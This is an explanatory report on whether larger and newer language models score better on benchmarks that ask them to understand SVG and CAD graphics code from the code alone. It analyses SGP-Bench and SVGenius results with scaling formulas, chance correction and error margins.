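# Do gains from larger and newer AI models carry over to narrow structured tests? The case of reading graphics code

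## What does it mean for a model to understand a drawing from its code?

A symbolic graphics program is code that draws a specific picture or three-dimensional shape when run. Many web icons, logos and designs for machine parts take this form. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read such code because it is text, and since about 2024 researchers have tested whether a model given only the code can answer questions about the picture. According to *PixelBench* (2026), a paper on a related task, the findings so far show that general-purpose models have usable geometric knowledge in symbolic form but do worse when a task requires precise spatial detail.

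Developers usually present a new model with its scores on broad tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and those scores have tended to rise with each larger or newer model. Reading a drawing from its code is a much narrower and rather unusual skill, so testing it is one way to check whether the gains on broad tests extend to such skills.

### Pictures written as code

Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is a text format for flat pictures, maintained by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. An SVG file lists shapes, with numbers for their positions and sizes and usually a colour for each, whereas a photograph file stores a grid of coloured dots. Simple shapes have plain names such as "circle" and "rect", and the "path" element covers everything else. W3C's *Chapter 9*, the specification's chapter on paths, compares a path to drawing with a pen on paper.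 The letter M moves the pen to a new point without drawing, L draws a straight line, C draws a curve, A draws an arc of an ellipse, and Z closes the outline by returning to its start. Coordinates follow each letter except Z. They are positions on the canvas if the letter is a capital and distances from the pen's current position if it is small, so a reader has to keep a running total to know where a point lies in a path written with small letters.

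Rendering turns the code into a picture. SVG follows what W3C's *Chapter 3*, on rendering, calls a painters model, in which the software paints the shapes one after another and a later shape can hide an earlier one. Some elements never appear and others appear several times, so the elements in the file do not match the things in the picture one to one.

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs do the same job for engineering drawings and solid objects. The manual for OpenSCAD, a free CAD tool, compares the software to a compiler that reads a file describing an object and renders the model. CadQuery, which *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes as the standard for scripted CAD in the open hardware community, lets engineers write such files in Python. A typical program draws a flat outline, stretches it into a solid (or "extrudes" it), and then adds other solids or cuts them away. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026)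 includes the code for a mounting plate with holes. The code draws each hole as a circle and extrudes it into a cylinder slightly longer than the plate is thick, presumably so that it cuts all the way through. One variable is named "plate_thickness". A reader can learn a good deal about the object from such a name before reading any of the geometry, which isn't possible with a bare SVG path.

### A working definition of understanding

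In *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a model's understanding of a graphics program as how well it can answer questions about the picture from the code alone, where the questions are easy for anyone who sees the picture. To build their test, SGP-Bench, they rendered each program and had a model with vision write multiple-choice questions about the image, which people then checked.

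Researchers can check whether the questions are as easy as the test requires. Qiu and colleagues showed 500 of the pictures and questions to 55 people, and the most common human answer matched the official one in 450 cases, or 90%. The mismatches matter little when models score 50% but more when they approach 90%. Later tests have kept much of the format. *SVGenius* (2025), for example, also uses four-option questions about SVG code, and separates questions about visible attributes, such as colour and quantity, from questions about meaning.

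The definition concerns only behaviour. A correct answer does not show that the model formed anything like an image, although Qiu and colleagues write of "visual imagination". The model may have used any clue in the code that happened to suggest the right answer, and the number of such clues depends heavily on the question.

### One drawing, three questions

Take this short SVG file, which draws four shapes:

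```
<svg viewBox="0 0 150 150">
  <circle cx="80" cy="60" r="6" fill="black"/>
  <ellipse cx="90" cy="60" rx="50" ry="28" fill="orange"/>
  <path d="M 50 60 L 10 35 L 10 85 Z" fill="orange"/>
  <circle cx="120" cy="52" r="5" fill="black"/>
</svg>
```

Suppose the first question is "What colour is the largest shape?", with the options orange, green, purple and grey. Only one of those words occurs in the file. A model can answer correctly by matching words, without knowing where anything is or which shape is largest.

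A viewer can see only one black dot, although the file contains two black circles. The first circle has its centre at (80, 60) and a radius of 6. The ellipse comes next in the file and stretches from 40 to 140 across and from 32 to 88 down. The dot is close to the middle of the ellipse, so the ellipse hides it completely. To count the visible dots correctly, a model has to know the painting order and compare two sets of coordinates.

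The last question is whether the picture shows a fish, a mushroom, a key or an umbrella. No word in the file helps. The ellipse is wider than it is tall. The triangle has one corner just inside the ellipse's left end and its other two further left, one higher and one lower, which makes a tail. The remaining dot sits near the right end and a little above the middle (vertical coordinates in SVG grow downwards), which makes an eye. A reader can tell that this is a fish only by putting all these positions together and knowing roughly what fish look like. If the six numbers in the path were changed so that the triangle hung point-down beneath the ellipse, the drawing would look more like an ice-cream cone, although every word in the file would be the same.

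Counting from code is easy when each object is one visible element, but it gets hard when shapes overlap or one object consists of many strokes. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) describes an easy case, in which a model answered questions about a photograph and about SVG code that reconstructed it. The model counted three buttons on a garment in the photograph but four, the correct number, in the code, where each button was an explicit mark without the texture of the cloth.

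### Parameters, compute and training loss

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a computer adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

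A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases together and trains in much the same way. Training is unusually uniform in Pythia, a research family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which were all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. A model generation is one release in a developer's series. Meta's Llama 3, from April 2024, and Llama 3.1, from July 2024, are two generations, and each includes models of several sizes.

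Researchers track pretraining by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed what has become the standard formula for it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

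L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B and the exponents a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

The original constants were somewhat off, partly because the fitting software stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from a published figure and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss from about 2.07 to 1.97. This means the probability the model typically gives the correct next token (a geometric mean) rises from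 12.6% to 13.9%.

That small, smooth improvement in loss does not determine how accuracy on questions about drawings will change. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall while predictions about path coordinates improve a lot, a little or not at all. The formula also leaves out the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and reason at length.

Multiple-choice scoring adds another difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* In the tests they studied, the model gives each option a probability, and the scorer rescales these to sum to one and takes the option with the highest as the model's answer. The result therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the correct option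 from 0.20 to 0.30, but also raises a tempting wrong one from 0.15 to 0.35. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen, but it now gets the question wrong. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling among the options, this held for only 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link further.

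Accuracy can also improve unevenly while the loss falls smoothly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model with loss L gets each token right with probability e^(-L), so it gets a whole answer of T tokens right with probability e^(-LT). For a ten-token answer, raising the success rate per token from 80% to 90% lifts accuracy from 11% to 35%, and a further rise to 95% lifts it to 60%. The fish question is somewhat similar, since the model has to get several facts about position right at once. Researchers disagree about how well fitted laws can predict benchmark accuracy despite this. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

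### Chance level, and narrow and general tests

A model that guesses at random among four options will be right about 25% of the time. That is the chance level. Qiu and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions, so a model that always picks the first option also gets about 25%. To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers rescale the score:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy - chance) / (1 - chance)

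Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. A raw accuracy of 55% on a four-option test becomes (0.55 - 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. On a test where the model writes its own answer and guessing almost never works, 55% stays close to 0.55. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction before relating accuracy to compute, and estimates the chance level from the scores of ten very small models instead of assuming it. The correction accounts only for blind guessing, so it doesn't help with a question like the one on colour above, where a single matching word gives the answer away.

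SGP-Bench is a narrow benchmark, with one kind of input and one kind of task. A general benchmark spans many subjects, and people use it to rank models overall. The best-known older example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model's average MMLU score can rise even if its scores in some subjects don't, so a higher MMLU score does not imply a higher score on any particular narrow test.

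### Larger is not the same as newer

The evidence on graphics code addresses both whether larger models do better and whether newer ones do, two questions that everyday talk of "better models" tends to merge. Comparing models within one family, such as the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, shows whether size helps. Testing whether newer releases help requires holding size fixed, as in a comparison of the 8-billion-parameter models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Comparing the small Llama 3 model with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reveals little about either question because both size and release change.

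A newer model can be smaller than its predecessor and still score higher. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as its predecessor Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on about four times as much text. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

Comparing larger models with smaller ones, or newer models with older ones, does not isolate a single cause. When two models in a family are trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one uses proportionally more compute, so an apparent gain from size is a gain from size and compute together. A new release may change the data, the training methods and much else. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews research finding that models with equal loss have matching abilities as long as their pretraining data is the same. A new generation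 rarely keeps the same data, so loss is a poor guide to ability across releases. The effect of size is hard to study at all in most closed commercial models, because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

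## Do larger models in the same family score higher?

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones in the same family. Qiu and colleagues tested eight families of open models at more than one size on SGP-Bench, and in all eight the largest model beat the smallest. But the gains are much smaller among very large models. On a second test, *SVGenius*, larger models in some families did far better on simple drawings but no better on some questions about complicated ones. Most of this evidence comes from models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers publish parameter counts.

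### How SGP-Bench works

SGP-Bench came out in 2024, and its paper was a spotlight at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The SVG part has 4,340 questions, four for each of 1,085 icons in 19 categories. 1,085 of the questions (presumably one per icon) are about what the drawing as a whole represents. The others are about colours, shapes and counts, or require reasoning about the object.

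The CAD part has 2,400 programs with one question each. Of these, 1,000 describe solid objects from the DeepCAD collection, 700 describe more complex solids from Autodesk's Fusion 360, and 700 describe flat engineering sketches. Each collection has its own notation, so the prompt includes an explanation of the syntax before the question.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the questions and answer options. The tested models had to answer in a fixed format. A script then extracted the chosen option and marked anything it could not match as wrong. A small model can therefore lose points because it is bad at following instructions, even if it understood the drawing.

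In the human check on 500 of the pictures, at least five people answered each question, and their most common answer matched the official one 90% of the time. They agreed with each other well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.7 to 0.85. Some of the mismatches are probably errors in the official answers. Such errors lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model would more often have given the true answer, so they should make the gains from size look slightly smaller than they are.

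### The scaling claim

Qiu and colleagues write that larger sizes "consistently lead to gains" and that understanding of graphics programs is "aligned with the scaling law of LLMs". Strictly, a scaling law is a fitted formula, and they did not fit one. In six of the eight families they ran only two sizes, which is too few to test one because a straight line passes through any two points. The caption of their results table suggests they meant only that larger models do better than smaller ones in the same family.

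The table below gives the scores for all eight families. The last two columns give the gain from the smallest model to the largest per tenfold increase in parameters, which the next part explains.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | SVG accuracy (%) | CAD accuracy (%) | SVG gain per tenfold | CAD gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 42.9, 54.8 | 55.0, 63.4 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
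| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 46.5, 57.4, 58.0 | 57.4, 68.8, 71.7 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 7, 32, 72, 110 | 37.6, 49.4, 46.6, 49.9 | 48.6, 57.5, 60.0, 63.2 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2, 7 | 31.7, 39.3 | 27.8, 47.6 | 14.0 | 36.4 |
| InternLM2 | 7, 20 | 38.2, 42.4 | 48.0, 52.5 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9, 34 | 35.5, 44.3 | 46.9, 58.3 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya 23 | 8, 35 | 29.0, 44.2 | 42.8, 48.8 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
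| Command R | 35, 104 | 46.1, 50.0 | 53.6, 58.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 |

Larger models in the same family nearly always score higher. Accuracy rises at all eleven steps from one model size to the next on CAD, and at ten of the eleven on SVG. If size made no difference and each family were equally likely to improve or decline, the chance of all eight families improving from their smallest model to their largest would be about 1 in 256.

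The exception is Qwen-1.5 on SVG, where the 72-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points below the 32-billion one. A loss on counting questions more than accounts for the drop. The 110-billion model scored only half a point above the 32-billion one. Qiu and colleagues quote only the smallest and largest Qwen-1.5 models when they discuss the effect of size, so that passage doesn't show the drop. The word "consistently" is therefore a little too strong for SVG.

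The paper's text also misreports Llama 3's improvement on CAD as 63.3% to 69.4%. In the table, those are the scores on the thousand DeepCAD objects alone. The averages over all 2,400 CAD questions are 55.0% and 63.4%, a gain of 8.4 points instead of 6.1, so the error understates the paper's case.

Larger commercial models also seem to score higher. GPT-4o scored 63.3% on SVG and GPT-4o mini 58.5%, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 56.5% and Claude 3 Haiku 48.6%. The developers describe GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku as the smaller or lighter models, but without parameter counts it is impossible to calculate how much scores rise with model size.

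### The gain per tenfold increase in parameters

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is a much bigger step than going from 72 to 110 billion, so the raw gains are hard to compare. Researchers usually measure size by ratios, as the loss formula in the previous section does by using a power of N. The corresponding measure for accuracy is

gain per tenfold = (S2 - S1) / log10(N2 / N1)

where S1 and S2 are the two scores in percent, and N1 and N2 are the two parameter counts. For Llama 3 on SVG, the score rises by 11.9 points and the size by a factor of 8.75. The logarithm of 8.75 is 0.942, so the gain is 11.9 / 0.942, or about 12.6 points per tenfold increase. After correction for chance, the two models score 23.9% and 39.7%, which is a gain of nearly 16 points for the same step in size.

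Llama 3.1 starts at a similar rate, gaining 11.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 8 and 70 billion. Between 70 and 405 billion, the rate falls to about 0.8 points. If the earlier rate had continued, the largest model would have scored about 66%, but it scored 58.0%. The rate also falls on CAD, from 12.1 points per tenfold increase to 3.8.

Part of this slowdown may come from how the researchers ran the largest model. According to the SGP-Bench code page, they used a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model, stored at lower precision, and limited the prompt and answer to a combined 8,192 tokens. This kind of compression usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The length limit could matter for long drawings, since path coordinates use many tokens, but the page includes no comparison with a run that was uncompressed or had no length limit.

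For Llama 3, the commands listed on the same page load the base version of the 8-billion model, which has only been pretrained, but the version of the 70-billion model that Meta trained to follow instructions. If the published scores came from those commands, some of the 11.9-point gain may reflect instruction training, especially since the test requires a strict answer format. However, the listed Llama 3.1 models are all instruction-trained, and their gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters is nearly as large, at 10.9 points, so instruction training is unlikely to explain most of the Llama 3 gain.

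The highest rates in the table are for families whose smallest model was barely better than guessing. Aya 23's 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% on SVG, and Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model scored 27.8% on CAD. A model that starts near chance can gain a lot just by learning to read the notation or to answer in the right form. The median rate across the eight families is about 11 points on SVG and 10 on CAD.

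Those gains are useful, but they require large increases in size. If scores kept rising with size at Llama 3's rate, a model would need more than 40 trillion parameters, about 600 times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model, to reach 90% on SVG. The results for Llama 3.1 suggest that even this estimate is too low.

### Sampling error

Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. A different set of 4,340 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate by how much. He treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

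SE = sqrt(p(1 - p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers drew many new sets of questions from the pool and computed the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the whole pool.

The leaderboard that Qiu and colleagues keep online lists a random guesser's score as 25.9%, although guessing should yield 25%. The standard error for a guesser on 4,340 questions is 0.66 points, so a deviation of 0.9 points is ordinary.

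A model that scores around 50% on the SVG questions has a standard error of 0.76 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 1.07 points (the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors), which gives a 95% margin of 2.1 points. Llama 3's gain of 11.9 points is far outside that margin. The 0.6-point difference between Llama 3.1's 70- and 405-billion-parameter models is well inside it, so the SVG scores don't show that the largest model is better. The 2.8-point drop in Qwen-1.5 is outside the margin and looks real.

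That calculation assumes the questions are independent, but SGP-Bench asks four about each drawing. A model that fails to recognise a fish in the code will probably also miss a question about the shape of its tail, and an icon made of long, tangled paths is likely to make all four questions hard. The 4,340 questions therefore provide less information than they would if each were about a different drawing.

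Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests of this kind. For every pair of questions in the same group, the method multiplies the model's deviations from its average score. It adds these products, divided by n squared, to the square of the simple standard error. If each group has m questions, and r is the average correlation between a model's results on two questions in a group, the formula becomes

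clustered SE = SE × sqrt(1 + (m - 1)r)

With four questions per drawing, the multiplier is sqrt(1 + 3r), where r is the correlation between results on the same drawing. It equals 1 if those results are unrelated. If they always agree, it equals 2, because the test then has only 1,085 independent observations.

Qiu and colleagues do not report r, but Miller's results on other tests give some idea of how much clustering increases the error. The clustered error was 1.10 times the simple one on RACE-H, a reading test with between three and four questions per passage. It was 1.88 times the simple one on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in ten languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. RACE-H is the closest to SGP-Bench in group size, so the multiplier may be fairly near 1, but questions about a drawing could easily depend on each other more than questions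 about a text do.

In the worst case, the margin for a difference between two models doubles to about 4.2 points. Llama 3's gain is still far larger than that. Qwen-1.5's drop becomes doubtful once r exceeds about 0.26, and the 3.9-point gain between the two Command R models becomes doubtful near the worst case. The slowdown in Llama 3.1 is less doubtful. Its largest model fell 8.2 points short of the earlier trend, which is more than the margin for that shortfall under both the simple formula (3.3 points) and the worst case (about 6.5).

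Giving all the models the same questions could instead narrow the margin, because part of the luck cancels out in a comparison if two models tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the simple margin of 2.1 points would shrink to about 1.5. A difference of 0.6 points would stand out only if the correlation were above 0.9. Anyone with the models' answers to each question could calculate both corrections exactly, but the published table has only averages.

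The grouping problem doesn't affect the CAD results because each program has only one question. With 2,400 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is 2.6 to 2.8 points. Llama 3.1's gain of 2.9 points between 70 and 405 billion parameters just exceeds that margin, so the largest model seems slightly better at CAD. Qwen-1.5's CAD scores rise with each increase in size, but the 2.5-point gain from 32 to 72 billion parameters could be noise.

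Few developers or researchers report such margins. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them, reports that researchers have mostly treated scores as exact. It adds that when a model picks its words partly at random, as most do by default, scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

### Newer families on the same questions

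The models in the original table date from 2024. *Leveraging Large Language Models For Scalable Vector Graphics Processing* (Malashenko, Jarsky and Efimova, 2025) tested newer models on a tenth of the SVG part, or 434 items. Qwen-2.5 scored 47.5% at 7 billion parameters and 56.7% at 72 billion, a gain of about 9 points for a tenfold increase in size. Qwen-3 scored 43.5% at 8 billion, 53.0% at 32 billion and 56.7% at 235 billion.

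With so few items, the margin of error for a difference between two models is over 6 points, before allowing for grouped questions. The gain from the small to the medium Qwen-3 model exceeds that margin, but the gain from the medium to the large one does not. The medium-to-large comparison is also hard to interpret because the 235-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 22 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it smaller by that count than the 32-billion model.

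OpenAI's GPT-4.1 comes in three versions, nano, mini and full, which scored 51.6%, 67.1% and 72.1%. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, but the scores rise in the expected order. Here too, the gain from nano to mini (15.5 points) is much larger than the gain from mini to full (5.0 points).

Among the smallest models, Llama 3.2 scored 16.8% with 1 billion parameters and 40.6% with 3 billion. The lower score is about four standard errors below what guessing would give, too far to be plausibly bad luck. The smaller model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Much of the gain between the two may therefore have little to do with reading graphics code, which is a reason to be careful with any trend that starts from a very small model.

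Malashenko and colleagues also judged a significant portion of SGP-Bench's items inaccurate. Their rerun supports the direction and rough size of the original finding, but because it used the same questions, it can't show whether other questions would give the same result.

### Simple and complicated drawings

*SVGenius*, a separate test, sorts its drawings by complexity. It started with over 100,000 icons from Iconfont, Alibaba's icon library, and narrowed them to 927 by automatic filtering and human review. It scored each icon on its number of paths, control points and complex commands such as curves, divided the icons into three levels, and kept 100 at each. Easy drawings average about 2 paths and 133 numbers in their code, medium ones about 10 paths and 740 numbers, and hard ones 16 paths and 1,149 numbers. SGP-Bench's SVG files average 5.5 paths and 334 numbers, which would put them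 between easy and medium.

The full test has 2,377 queries, which also cover editing and generating SVG code. For the part on understanding, a vision model from the Qwen family wrote the questions from the rendered pictures, and people checked them. The creators call the questions about visible attributes perceptual, and those about meaning or likely use semantic. These are the accuracies of three Qwen3 models, in percent:

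| Model | Perceptual, easy | Perceptual, medium | Perceptual, hard | Semantic, easy | Semantic, medium | Semantic, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.9 | 22.4 | 28.9 | 42.0 | 44.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.0 | 43.6 | 22.2 | 44.1 | 46.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.6 | 42.1 | 24.4 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 42.2 |

On easy perceptual questions, the largest model beat the smallest by 24.7 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Nearly all of that gain came between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On hard perceptual questions, all three models scored close to chance, with the smallest scoring slightly higher than the other two.

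The reliability of this contrast depends on the number of questions at each level, which the paper does not state but which can be inferred from the percentages. The smallest model's 46.91% on easy perceptual questions matches 38 right out of 81, and its 22.37% on medium ones matches 17 out of 76. The hard scores are all multiples of 1/45, which fits 45 questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores fit 93 easy and 78 medium questions, so the models apparently did not all answer the same set. The paper describes three independent runs per setting, but an average of three differing runs would usually fall between the scores possible in a single run. More runs would in any case reduce only the error from a model's randomness, not the error from the choice of questions.

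The largest model's gain over the smallest on the 81 easy perceptual questions is clear, since the margin of error for the difference is about 15 points. On the 45 hard perceptual questions, the margin is about 18 points. The largest model scored 4.4 points lower than the smallest on these, a difference of two questions, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 14. This does not show that size has no effect on hard perceptual questions, but it does suggest that the effect is smaller than on easy ones, because the two changes in score differ by 29 points, with a margin of about 23.

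Even these margins may be slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that the usual formula gives unreliable intervals for small tests. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which covers the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the observed count. For the 32-billion model's 11 right answers out of 45, it runs from 14% to 39%, so the model could be guessing or have a modest but real ability.

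On semantic questions about hard drawings, however, accuracy rises from 22.2% to 42.2% between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, slightly more than the margin of 19 points, and then stays the same. So even within Qwen3, larger models can score higher on complicated drawings.

*SVGenius* also tests two other families, which help show which results are particular to Qwen3. Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter model scored 24.7 points higher than its 3-billion-parameter model on easy perceptual questions, but only 1.3 points higher on medium ones and 2.2 points lower on hard ones. Its gains on semantic questions were below 5 points at every level, despite 24 times as many parameters. The second family is a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, retrained on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. Their scores on hard perceptual questions rose with size, from 17.8% at 1.5 billion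 parameters to 35.6% at 7 billion and 42.2% at 32 billion. The total gain of 24.4 points exceeds the margin of 18.

Scores on easy perceptual questions rose by 21 to 25 points in all three families, while scores on hard perceptual questions rose in only one. Three families and 45 questions per score are too few to show whether the retraining caused this difference.

*SVGenius* concludes that scale brings substantial improvements within families, but it supports this with results on fixing bugs in SVG code. On that task, Qwen3 improved with size even for hard drawings, from 0% at 1.7 billion parameters to 25.3% at 8 billion and 40.9% at 32 billion. A model can often repair a malformed tag or path command without working out what the drawing looks like, so this is evidence more about handling code than about understanding the picture.

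## Do newer generations of models score higher?

In most published comparisons on graphics code, newer models score higher than older ones of the same size. The best published score on SGP-Bench's SVG questions rose from 67.4% in 2024 to 77.5% in August 2025. On geometry problems that come with drawing code, the gain from GPT-4o to o1, both OpenAI models from 2024, was much larger. The evidence for further progress from o1 to GPT-5 is weaker than it appears from the overall scores.

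### Pairs of equal size

Qiu and colleagues tested four pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer model of the same size from the same developer. The table also includes Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose sizes Anthropic does not publish. Scores are percentages, with the older model first.

| Generations | Parameters (billions) | SVG accuracy | SVG gain | CAD accuracy | CAD gain |
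|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | 8 | 42.9, 46.5 | 3.6 | 55.0, 57.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | 70 | 54.8, 57.4 | 2.6 | 63.4, 68.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 | 72 | 46.6, 53.7 | 7.1 | 60.0, 69.2 | 9.2 |
| InternLM2, InternLM2.5 | 7 | 38.2, 42.1 | 3.9 | 48.0, 56.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unpublished | 56.5, 67.4 | 10.9 | 64.4, 74.2 | 9.8 |

Every newer model beat its predecessor on both the SVG and CAD parts of the test. The Qwen and Claude gains on SVG exceed the worst-case margin of about 4.2 points. The larger Llama model's SVG gain is the least certain, since it falls inside the margin if the correlation between results on the same drawing exceeds about 0.18. On CAD, only the smaller Llama model's gain is inside the margin. That model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the thousand DeepCAD objects (62.6% against 63.3%) but gained enough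 on the other two collections to score higher overall.

The Qwen gain is measured from a low baseline, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model scored below the 32-billion-parameter version. Compared with the best Qwen-1.5 model, which has 110 billion parameters, Qwen-2 scored 3.8 points higher and is about two-thirds the size.

Some of the published averages do not quite match the scores for the five types of SVG question. Weighting those scores by the number of questions of each type gives gains of 3.1 and 3.3 points for the two Llama pairs, 7.1 for Qwen and 2.5 for InternLM. All four pairs still improve, but the InternLM gain is about a third smaller than the one calculated from the published averages.

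The mismatch is much larger for two OpenAI models. Qiu and colleagues report averages of 49.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 60.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 63.3% for GPT-4o, but the scores by question type imply averages of 68.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 70.0% for GPT-4o. The error is most likely in the scores for questions about what the whole drawing represents. GPT-4o's listed score on these is 78.7%, far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 50.5%, and a score of about 52% would fit GPT-4o's published average. GPT-4o clearly beats GPT-3.5 Turbo either way, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

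### What equal size holds fixed

Two models of equal size need roughly the same memory and arithmetic to process one token, but the newer one may have been trained on more text, and so with more compute. The developer may also have added more code to the training data, changed how the model learns to follow instructions, or let it accept longer inputs. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed.

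The smaller Llama pair may also consist of a base model and an instruction-trained one, if the published scores came from the commands on the SGP-Bench code page. Part of the 3.6-point gain could then come from following the answer format better. The larger pair doesn't have this problem.

The newer Claude model may also differ in size from the older one, since "Sonnet" is Anthropic's name for the middle tier of its product range, not for a fixed size. The 10.9-point gain shows that the newer model was much better at this task, but not how the two would compare at the same size.

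### Larger gains in a 2025 rerun

*InternVL3.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models that accept text and images, includes newer results on SGP-Bench's SVG questions. Accuracy rose between InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 at all three sizes: from 50.6% to 54.9% at 8 billion parameters, from 52.9% to 58.5% at 14 billion, and from 59.1% to 69.5% at 38 billion. Each gain exceeds even the worst-case margin.

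One way to judge such gains is to ask how much larger the old model would have to be to match the new one. Between 8 and 38 billion parameters, InternVL3 gained about 12.6 points per tenfold increase in size. If that rate applied throughout,

equivalent increase in size = 10^(gain / 12.6)

The 4.3-point gain at 8 billion parameters would then match the gain from making a model 2.2 times as large, and the 5.6-point gain at 14 billion would match the gain from making it 2.8 times as large. Llama 3 improved with size at nearly the same rate, so the smaller Llama pair's 3.6-point gain matches the gain from making a model 1.9 times as large.

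The conversion does not work at 38 billion parameters because InternVL3 had almost stopped improving with size. Its 78-billion-parameter model scored 60.3%, only 1.2 points above the 38-billion one. The new 38-billion model scored 9.2 points higher than the old 78-billion one, so the new generation raised the score much more than doubling the old model's size did.

Not every newer or larger model scored higher, however. InternVL3.5's 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.8 points below the 4-billion version. It also scored lower than its predecessor on questions about shape (53.4%, down from 59.1%), although its overall score rose. Among the models that Malashenko and colleagues ran on a tenth of the same questions, Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 4 points below Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion, a difference within the margin of error.

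In the same rerun, GPT-5 scored 77.5%, 14.2 points above the average that Qiu and colleagues published for GPT-4o. Two different groups ran the models on the same questions, about a year apart. Several older models have exactly the same scores in the newer table as in the original, including on each question type, which suggests that the InternVL team copied them. Those rows therefore can't show whether the two groups' methods produce the same scores.

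### When a newer model scores badly

Gemma 3 is a later generation of Google's open models than Gemma 1.1, but its 12-billion-parameter model scored lower. It scored 30.5% in the InternVL3.5 results, while Qiu and colleagues reported 39.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1. The 12-billion-parameter model was at or near chance on questions about shape, meaning and reasoning. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 54.7%, so the smaller Gemma 3 may have had trouble with the answer format or some other part of the set-up.

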